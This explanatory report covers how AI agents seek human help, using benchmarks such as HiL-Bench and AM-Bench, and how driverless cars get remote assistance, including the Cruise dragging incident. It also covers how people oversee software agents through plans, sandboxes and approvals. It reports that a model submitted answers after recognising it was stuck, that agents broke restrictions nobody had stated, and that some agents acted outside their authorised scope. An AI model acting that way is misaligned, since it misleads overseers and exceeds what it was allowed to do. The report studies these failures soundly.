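An agent that follows the cost rule but overrates its own work will ask for help too rarely. Most tests from 2026 find that AI agents do ask too rarely, and that many of their questions are poorly targeted. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from HiL-Bench, a benchmark from Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers.

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 tasks that leading models can usually complete, from which trained annotators removed or muddled facts the work depends on. Half the tasks require changes to real software projects, and the other half require a query in SQL, the standard database language, to answer a question written in plain English. Each task has three to five gaps, 1,131 in all. Of the gaps, 42% are missing facts, as when a request to count "quick pit stops"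 gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when a question about schools in northern California then names southern ones.

Agents discover most of the gaps only as they work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the text of the database tasks and ask questions, but had no access to the databases or their documentation, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent therefore can't ask all its questions at the start. It has to begin the work, then stop and ask when it finds a gap it can't resolve by looking further.

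A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulates the person who answers the agent's questions. It compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise, it receives only the words "irrelevant question". A very broad question gets no answer, and a question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one.

### Scoring the questions

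Trinh and colleagues score the questions with two fractions:

precision = questions that target a gap / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

An agent could reach full recall by asking about everything, or high precision by asking one safe question. Ask-F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

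Suppose an agent resolves four of a task's five gaps but asks 50 questions. Recall is 80% and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall is 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

The benchmark separately records pass@3, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly in at least one of three runs. The table compares pass@3 when the agent has all the facts from the start with pass@3 when it must ask for them.

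| Model | All facts given | Must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
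| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text gives the best scores with questions as 38% and 12% instead of 39.3% and 9.4%.

The drop in completed tasks looks worse than the drop in gaps resolved, partly because an agent must resolve every gap to complete a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 14% of runs, and would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. That is close to Claude's 39.3% on database queries. Real gaps and runs are not independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, an agent can evidently notice most of what is missing and fail most of its tasks.

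Every model had more trouble with software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much general engineering practice that they fill gaps with whatever programmers usually do, and that gaps in an unfamiliar company's definitions are easier to recognise.

### Not noticing, carrying on and asking too broadly

A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and the researchers checked samples by hand. The two GPT models mostly failed to notice that anything was missing, so the option of asking was of little use to them. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task. Each question can resolve only one gap and the tasks have four on average, so even perfect questions would have left three-quarters of the gaps open. In one run, GPT-5.4 was asked for mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. Various wrong beliefs made up 76–88%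 of the two models' reasoning failures on database tasks when they had nobody to ask, and 79–84% when they did.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a problem and carried on anyway. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a post on Scale's website, reports that in 45% of Claude's "alignment" failures, where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes facts up, Claude recognised that it was stuck and still submitted an answer. That was nine of only 20 failed runs on database tasks, all from the condition in which the agent had no way to ask. The 45% therefore doesn't measure how often Claude ignores its own doubts when help is available. When it could ask, the count was eight out of 20.

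Gemini 3.1 Pro asked too broadly on database tasks, averaging 6.6 questions per task, and nearly two-thirds of them addressed none of the gaps in the task. Trinh and colleagues treat these patterns as stable traits of each model family, but their table only partly supports this. On software tasks, Claude's questions had the lowest precision, at 26.3%, about half its precision on database queries.

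The three failures need different remedies. If an agent notices a problem but carries on, its builders can lower its threshold for asking or forbid it from submitting work it has marked as doubtful. Neither measure helps if the agent doesn't notice the problem. Vague questions mostly waste the overseer's time, though a patient overseer may still work out what the agent needs.

### Training a model to ask

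Trinh and colleagues tested whether training could improve a model's questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 other tasks from each domain. The model earned 0.3 for each question that found a new gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a run, it also earned a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found.

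In a task with four gaps, a hit therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, and asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. This strongly encourages asking. The reward included nothing for completing the task.

A chart in *HiL Bench*, the version of the paper on Scale's website, gives the scores before and after training:

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Pass@3 before | Pass@3 after |
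|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Some of the skill carried over between domains. Judging from the chart's labels, the model trained only on software tasks reached an Ask-F1 of 30% on database queries, and the one trained only on database queries reached 12% on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models learned to detect uncertainty they could not resolve themselves, not just habits specific to one kind of work.

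That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Every task in the training set had gaps, so the model may have learned to expect them. A test on complete tasks would show whether it now asks when nothing is missing. But the model's precision also rose, which wouldn't happen if it had merely learned to ask more. The samples are also small enough that, with 30 test tasks, the rise from 1% to 7% on software amounts to about two tasks.

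Other researchers have had some success training models to ask questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes CLARITI, a model that asks a simulated user questions before any programming starts. Its training favoured questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could answer. It led to the same share of solved tasks as GPT-5 (36.8%), but asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. *CLEAT* (2026) tested its trained agent on complete instructions as well as vague ones, which makes it a useful supplement to HiL-Bench. The agent asked questions in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases.

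### How far the result depends on the test

HiL-Bench uses tasks with gaps that agents can rarely fill by guessing. It includes a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, and it excludes any gap that an experienced developer would fill correctly by default, such as the number of times a program should retry a connection. This makes the scores easy to interpret, because a correct result is unlikely to be a lucky guess. But people leave many details out of ordinary requests because any sensible choice will do, and an agent that asked about all of them would be tiresome. The results therefore don't measure how often failing to ask does harm in everyday use.

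*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) removes details from long tasks and then runs agents on them to see what happens. It classes each gap as critical, divergent or benign according to the outcomes, so that a test can penalise questions about benign gaps. Across the 285 tasks, models differ widely in how well they recover by asking.

The simulated human makes the test harder than real life in some ways and easier in others. In checks against human judgements, the model that plays the human recognised 91% of valid questions. If each valid question independently has a 91% chance of being accepted, an agent that asks one valid question about each of four gaps gets all four answers 69% of the time. It can rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection still lowers its precision. A colleague would be more likely to reply "what do you mean?" than "irrelevant question", and would probably answer both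 halves of a double question.

On the other hand, the simulated human always has the exact answer and gives it in full. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) compared simulated and real people on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. Across 79 sessions, 19 participants held facts that were missing from the agent's request and records. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the real people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate how much an agent gains from asking, since people don't always think to mention what matters.

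Zhou then adjusted the simulated user to behave more like the participants and tested four leading models with it. When facts were missing, 58–98% of the models' first plans were unworkable, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts. The models were only slightly more likely to uncover facts that would change the best plan (39–52%) than similar-sounding facts that wouldn't (32–41%).

### Newer models and different software

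The four models in the main HiL-Bench table date from early 2026. The paper's appendix adds later models, of which GPT-5.5 shows the largest change: it completed 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Its recall on those tasks was 55%, contrary to the main text's claim that no model exceeds 50%. Across both domains, GPT-5.5 completed 29% of tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 27% with an Ask-F1 of 42%. Small differences in these totals mean little. In June 2026 the public ranking, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 27.67%, plus or minus 5.32 points, and placed it joint first with three models that scored between 20% and 25%. All of these models have since had successors.

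The harness may matter as much as the model. The main HiL-Bench runs used SWE-Agent, a research harness whose instructions tell the agent to consult a knowledgeable colleague about anything it can't resolve. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with commercial coding tools. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, completed 7% of tasks with its standard settings. After the researchers added a purpose-built tool for asking questions and told the agent that it must ask or it would fail, its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 and it completed 53% of tasks. Similar changes raised the completion rate of Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, from 3% to 15% at best.

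Part of the explanation is that some harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent has moved from planning to programming, a product decision that companies can reverse. Codex's score jumped with no change of model, which is also evidence against the original paper's description of poor help-seeking as a flaw in the models themselves. Still, 53% is well below what agents achieve with all the facts. And because every HiL-Bench task has gaps, telling an agent that it must ask or fail can only help on that benchmark. On complete tasks the same instruction might produce many pointless questions, and the researchers don't report testing that.

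Tests outside programming mostly give similar results. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports on DiscoBench, a benchmark from Tencent and Tsinghua University with 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 ambiguous points. Without a hint that a question might be ambiguous, the best of eleven models answered 43.1% correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.8%. Searching again often did worse than guessing, presumably because it can't reveal, for example, which of two people with the same name the user meant.

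Models that interpret images have the same difficulty. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, a benchmark in which a model may need to ask somebody to move an obstacle or change the camera angle. In one set of images, accuracy fell from 98.3% when the objects were visible to 8.2% when blocks hid them. Some models appeared to seek help, but one of them chose meaningless requests, such as rewinding the video of a sketch, more often than sensible ones. Reinforcement learning helped here too. It rewarded a right answer more than a request, which gave the model a reason to ask only when stuck. After this training, two small models scored 37.4% and 38.6%, higher than all 22 models the researchers had tested earlier.

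### Asking for permission

HiL-Bench covers missing facts and unclear wishes but not permission, and current agents seem especially poor at noticing when they need permission. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in the others the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the restrictions are either ambiguous or missing. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

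| Missing from the task | Finished the work | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without the restrictions, the agents finished as much work as before, but they broke a rule in every finished run. This is partly because the test held them to rules that nobody had told them. A new employee might also open a file that no one had marked as private. Still, an overseer who checks only whether the work is finished would miss these violations.

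Averaged over the models, the agents asked a question in 8.5–10.7% of the incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody answered, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by assuming that each run that asked would have matched the average result on the complete version of the task. On that estimate, answers would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. These gains imply that the agents asked in roughly a third of the runs without a goal and about one in twenty without restrictions. The estimate assumes that a person would supply everything missing, which Zhou's participants often failed to do. Each run was also limited to five minutes, so some agents may have run out of time before asking.

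Agents respond to stated limits on their authority. *DelegationBench* (2026) compared ten models with human annotators on when to act, ask or refuse, and found that changes in the scope of a permission affected the models' decisions more sharply than the annotators'. When agents do ask, overseers would often have to give more than approval. In 120 of the 227 runs that ended with a question, the agent asked only for permission, and approval resolved 97.5% of those. In the other 107, the agent offered a choice between alternatives, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information, so a bare "yes" would not have told it what to do.

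## How does a driverless car get help from a distant person?

Most of what outsiders know about remote help for driverless cars comes from the companies that run them. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies about their remote staff, and his office published the replies in a single file. The first letter, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), is from a developer of driverless lorries. The companies were writing to a critic, and none disclosed how often its vehicles need help, but they said more about what happens when a vehicle does.

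### From question to decision

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in six American cities, can send questions to a distant person. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the car sends a question about which lane they are meant to close. According to Waymo's letter, the software may request help even when it could confidently proceed, because more context might help. Software agents showed the opposite habit in HiL-Bench. An early request has little downside for the taxi, since its software stays in control and keeps working on the problem while it waits. Waymo states that the software settles the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies, though the company gives no figure. If this is right, a count of requests would greatly overstate how often a person's answer changes what a car does.

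Waymo's system passes the request to an available remote assistant whom the company has certified for that type of question. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras next to a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The assistant can compare the two to look for errors in the software's interpretation, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

The assistant may reply by stating which lane is closed and leaving the software to plan around it, or may ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, the assistant proposes a path. Waymo says the average time between request and reply is "a matter of seconds". The assistant then returns to a common pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car. Some requests have nothing to do with the road, such as a check on whether the cabin is clean.

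Before acting on a reply, the software checks it against what the sensors currently detect. In a video that Waymo cites, an assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road is clear, the car reverses to make space, the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does.

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would refuse dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the replies, questions this, partly because a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus in Austin after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The software is probably better at rejecting a path blocked by a physical obstacle than at rejecting a false answer to a question it sent. If a proposed path runs into a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist. But if an assistant wrongly says that a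 lane is open or that a sign doesn't apply, the software may have nothing to check the answer against, since it asked because it couldn't tell.

### Advice, nudges and remote driving

The companies differ in how far they let a distant person go.

| Company | What its remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give a lorry information or advice when it asks |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes |
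| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to move or stop |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, assess a scene on request, and suggest a path |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a lane or path; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, and nudge the car forwards or backwards; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

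May Mobility's remote staff mainly approve manoeuvres that would take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". They have no access to the steering, brakes or accelerator. Aurora also rules out remote control and gives security as a reason, since an intruder can't steer or brake a lorry that accepts no such commands from a distance.

Tesla's letter defends letting remote staff control the car directly rather than only advise it. A car may stop in a dangerous place where its software finds no acceptable way forward. If staff could only give advice, the car would stay there until somebody reached it, but Tesla's staff can move it promptly. They may do so only after every other option has failed. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Elsewhere the letter gives a stricter condition, that the car must be at a standstill before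 direct control can begin. The software also checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before accepting commands.

Some tools are harder to classify. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the SAE J3016 definition of remote driving, which covers real-time performance of "part or all" of the driving task, at any speed. Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that would let a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to creep forward "at fixed steering angles", out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder. The letter doesn't make clear whether the software still plans and checks that movement. If the prompt instead goes straight to the motor and the wheels, using the tool would be remote driving. Waymo reports that nobody had used it outside training by February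 2026.

### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, which are in the Philippines. Markey's office collected the other companies' figures, some of them in later correspondence.

| Company | Reported delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, and 500 ms at worst |
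| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to person, 80 ms from person to vehicle |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure given |

These transmission times, which exclude the seconds a person spends looking and thinking, matter a great deal for remote driving. At 25 mph a car covers about 11 metres a second, so a driver in the car who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a child in the road travels about 17 metres before braking. With Waymo's American delay, a remote driver would see the child 150 milliseconds late, and the command to brake would take another 150 milliseconds to reach the car. The car would travel about 20 metres before braking, or 22 metres with the overseas delay. Delay also makes steering harder, because a remote driver who corrects a drift sees no effect for a fraction of a second and may correct again, making the car swing too far the other way.

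Low speed limits the danger from a delay. At Tesla's maximum of 10 mph, an extra 0.3 seconds adds about 1.3 metres to the distance travelled before braking. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but doesn't specify whether that is one-way or round-trip. Tesla's missing figure would be the most useful, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that openly allows remote driving.

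Delay has much less effect on advice. Suppose an assistant needs eight seconds to study the cones and answer. With transmission in both directions, the total is 8.3 seconds from an American centre and 8.5 from the Philippines, and the left lane will still be closed when the answer arrives. If the assistant suggests a path and something has since moved into it, the software can wait, as it did for the cyclist.

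Waymo argues that physical distance matters less than the route through the network, and notes that its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office responds that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer. Both statements are true, but the extra 0.2 seconds over a round trip hardly matters for a question about cones. It could matter for something that changes quickly, for example if the software misreads a traffic light that has just turned red and relies on the person's answer. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe limit on delay for this kind of help.

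### Who answers

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 vehicles, and roughly half of its assistants work in the Philippines. In training, assistants study how the software works, shadow experienced staff, practise on recordings of real events and handle live requests under supervision. They must pass a test for each type of request, and they retrain and recertify every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification until they complete remedial training. An American group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing.

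Motional's training takes about 60 days. May Mobility's trainees start in simulation, then move to real vehicles on private roads and finally to supervised work on public roads. Aurora has retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers as assistants.

Assistants' working hours vary more between companies than their training does. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's spend just under seven hours on active work and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours in the seat, for at most five days in a row. Waymo's published examples are nine-hour shifts, including one from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Its assistants can log out for a break at any time because the system reassigns their requests. Waymo grades them on both correctness and handling time.

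Markey's office objects that Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in local American road rules and keeps the most complex urgent work in the United States. Neither side offers evidence on whether assistants with American licences give better answers. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and visited one of its centres for several days. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that the programme followed the industry's guidelines on remote assistance.

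### When no answer comes

Remote help may fail, because the connection drops or the person can't resolve the problem either. Aurora requires that its lorries stay safe in that case, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's and Zoox's vehicles also stop on their own. If remote help can't get a vehicle moving again, somebody has to go to it, and Waymo and Motional have field staff for this.

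In most situations this stop, the minimal risk condition, is a sound choice. A stationary car can't run into anybody, and if another vehicle hits it, the impact is usually less severe than if both were moving towards each other. Stopping also gives people time to help. A car parked at the kerb can wait ten seconds for an answer that would come too late if it were about to enter a junction at 30 mph. If a sensor has failed or heavy rain has blinded it, waiting is usually better than driving on.

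But the engineer Philip Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the risk in a "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that SAE J3016, which defines the term, disclaims any coverage of safety. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) notes that the practice of stopping assumes everyone else on the road can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

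The driver behind may be unable to stop in time. In earlier simulations, several of Brettin's colleagues varied how hard a remotely driven car braked after losing its connection on a city street, and how fast the driver behind reacted. They concluded that braking in a straight line could be unsafe. In a simplified example, two cars are travelling at 25 mph, 10 metres apart. The first brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in about 8 metres, leaving the second car 18 metres to stop. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the car needs almost 25 metres, so it hits the first. If the first car had braked at only 3 metres per second squared, it would have taken 21 metres to stop, and the second would have stopped with about 6 metres to spare. Brettin and colleagues therefore argue that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called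 a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well.

They also describe a problem that can arise when a person helps a car beyond its operational design domain. For example, the connection might fail while a remote operator is guiding a car through roadworks that it can't handle. The operator can then no longer control the car, and its software wasn't designed for these conditions, so nobody can count on it to choose a good place to stop. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it. SAE J3016 doesn't resolve this problem. It handles a lost connection through "failure mitigation", such as stopping in the lane, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

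Companies now decide where people may guide vehicles remotely based mainly on network quality, but nobody can guarantee a mobile connection. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote guidance only where a dedicated onboard system could bring the vehicle to an adequate stop without any connection. This would exclude some of the places where help is most useful, at least until somebody builds a stopping system that can handle them. It would also make safety depend on the stopping system, which engineers can test in advance.

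### Where a stopped car does harm

A driverless car can stop correctly but in the wrong place. Tandon and colleagues list incidents, mostly in California and Texas, from hearings, city documents and news reports. In 2023, around ten driverless taxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, several cars pulled over in a storm, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In March 2026, another car in Austin stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it away by hand. The December 2025 power cut in San Francisco stranded more cars than these incidents did.

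These cases show that such harm occurs, but not how often. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their table is a small sample drawn from inconsistent records, and they don't compare it with the number of stops that caused no trouble. Some entries aren't about stopping, such as cars that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. Still, the sample shows why a fallback can't be judged by its collision rate alone. A car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anyone might count as a success in its operator's crash statistics, even though it delays a patient's care.

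Remote assistance can shorten such a blockage, but it adds a step between the emergency crew and the car. A police officer who wants a human driver to move can wave or shout. To move a driverless car, the officer may first have to contact the operations centre and explain the situation to someone who sees the street through cameras. Tandon and colleagues therefore want cars to follow instructions from people at the scene. They cite a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures in about 0.6 seconds with almost 97% accuracy, though only in controlled tests with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, bad weather or an ambiguous wave could make recognition much harder, and a car would also need to judge whether the person waving has any authority.

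### The Cruise collision

After a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did further harm by trying to reach a better place to stop. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the collision. It filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Koopman, who combined the reports' timelines, advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

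At about 9:29 p.m. a Nissan with a human driver struck a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk, throwing her into the path of the taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her at about 18.6 mph and its left front wheel ran over her. This is what followed, counted from the moment when the taxi hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | The taxi comes to a stop with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts moving again to pull over |
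| Within 5 seconds | Remote assistants connect, while it is still moving |
| 5.8 seconds | The software registers a problem with the wheels and begins another stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

According to Exponent, the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. They detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the neighbouring lane. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software treated a side collision as less severe and tried to stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and moved the car on.

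A camera on the taxi's left side had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The drag ended because the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which put the software into a degraded state. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel, the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

No remote assistant could have prevented the first impact. The woman entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it, which is less time than a person needs to react, even without a network delay. Sources disagree about whether the software could have prevented it. Exponent concludes in its report's summary that the collision may not have been avoidable, while Koopman cites calculations in the same report according to which the taxi would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane.

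The second movement was different because the car had already stopped. It set off again after only 0.05 seconds, a third of the time Waymo's signal needs to travel one way. Cruise had a working connection and people ready to use it, but its software moved the car without waiting for them. One assistant later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". They connected within five seconds, so a pause of perhaps 20 seconds would probably have given them time to see that somebody had been hit.

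Koopman concludes that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and shouldn't move until its software has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath. He suspects that Cruise chose the opposite because the public had criticised its cars for blocking streets. That pressure was reasonable, and the incidents that Tandon and colleagues collected show why a city wants stranded cars out of the way. But the two demands conflict less than they seem to. After an ordinary software failure, the main danger is usually from other traffic, and clearing the lane reduces it. The main danger after a collision may be to someone under the car, where its sensors are weakest, and it is worth blocking traffic for half a minute to check.

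Waiting helps only if the person then gives the right answer, and the rest of that evening gives some reason to doubt that they would. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that the assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, had alerted them. Cruise's incident team first rated the event as minor because, according to Quinn Emanuel, the remote assistance team had described it as a "minor collision". The connection did help eight minutes after the impact, when emergency workers used it to ask the assistants to keep the car still while they freed the woman. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of failing to disclose the second movement.

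Cars from other companies may still move after a collision without waiting for a person. Waymo wrote in a February 2026 letter that an alert should reach its staff about 100 milliseconds after a collision so that they can confirm it, but that the car will pull over whether or not they do. Waymo didn't explain in the letter how the software first makes sure that nobody is under the car.

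## How do people direct software agents while they work?

A remote assistant usually helps a driverless taxi only when the taxi's software is in difficulty. People who give work to a software agent have more chances to direct it. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to merge the duplicate customers in her firm's database. She can write instructions before it starts, review its plan, approve each command before it runs, interrupt it, and answer its questions. These forms of direction catch different mistakes and take different amounts of her time.

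### Instructions and plans

Instructions take little effort because a person writes them once and they apply to every step. A bookkeeper, for example, might write that the newest address is the correct one and that the agent must not touch the archive. But instructions only prevent problems that the writer foresees, and in HiL-Bench agents discovered most of the gaps in their tasks only as they worked. Instructions also work only if the agent follows them, and in 2026 some laboratories' agents acted outside their authorised scope.

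Companies therefore add technical limits. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, which OpenAI (2026) describes as a boundary that limits where the agent can write files and whether it can reach the network. The boundary holds even if the agent misreads an instruction, but it doesn't prevent mistakes inside the permitted area. For example, the bookkeeper's agent needs permission to change customer records to do its job, so a sandbox wouldn't stop it from changing them incorrectly.

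Reviewing a plan lets users correct the whole approach before the agent changes anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Plan Mode in which it sets out its intended steps and waits for the user to edit or approve them. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the company added this mode because a task may need dozens of actions, and users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. If the agent plans to keep the newer of two records and delete the older, a bookkeeper can object that the older one holds the payment history. She might easily miss the deletion if she were reviewing a long series of commands one at a time. But she has to read and understand the plan, and it can't cover what the agent will discover only later.

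### Planning a drive on Mars

Plan review matters most when nobody can step in afterwards. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars that Anthropic's Claude had planned. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026) gives their lengths as 210 and 246 metres. Claude chose the waypoints, the places where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Human planners at the laboratory normally do this.

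A signal from Earth took about 20 minutes to reach the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, so the rover averaged about 1.6 metres a minute. If it had headed for a hazard, it would have gone about 65 metres further in the 40 minutes it took for its pictures to reach Earth and a stop command to come back. JPL's planners therefore send a complete route and see the result later.

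The engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The team then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars.

Engineers also changed the route. Anthropic reports that ground-level photographs, which Claude hadn't seen, gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so they divided that stretch more finely. The company calls the changes minor. In its release, JPL confirms the simulation but doesn't mention these edits, and describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners". If Anthropic's account is right, that description fits Claude's draft better than the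 route the rover received.

The engineers improved the plan because they had information that Claude lacked. A second look at the same orbital images might not have revealed the ripples. The engineers also didn't have to foresee every rock, since the rover's own navigation system steers around obstacles between waypoints. They estimate that Claude will halve their planning time, but two drives totalling 456 metres are little evidence of how often its plans would need larger corrections. Most people who direct software agents have no simulator as good as JPL's, although the bookkeeper could have her agent practise on a copy of the database.

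### Approvals, interruptions and questions

A person who approves each of an agent's actions can stop a harmful command before it does damage, even if nobody thought to forbid it in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that the product's default settings at the time required approval for every file change and every command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

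*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns and that each user message sets off about ten actions, or about 40 in all. If half of them needed approval and each request took ten seconds to read, the bookkeeper would spend less than four minutes reading, but she would have to be at her desk for all 20 requests. Each command may also look harmless by itself even if together they do something she doesn't want.

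Products let users reduce the number of approval requests. In Codex, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. In Anthropic's apps, a user can let Claude read a calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation. The bookkeeper could let her agent search the records and require approval only for deletions.

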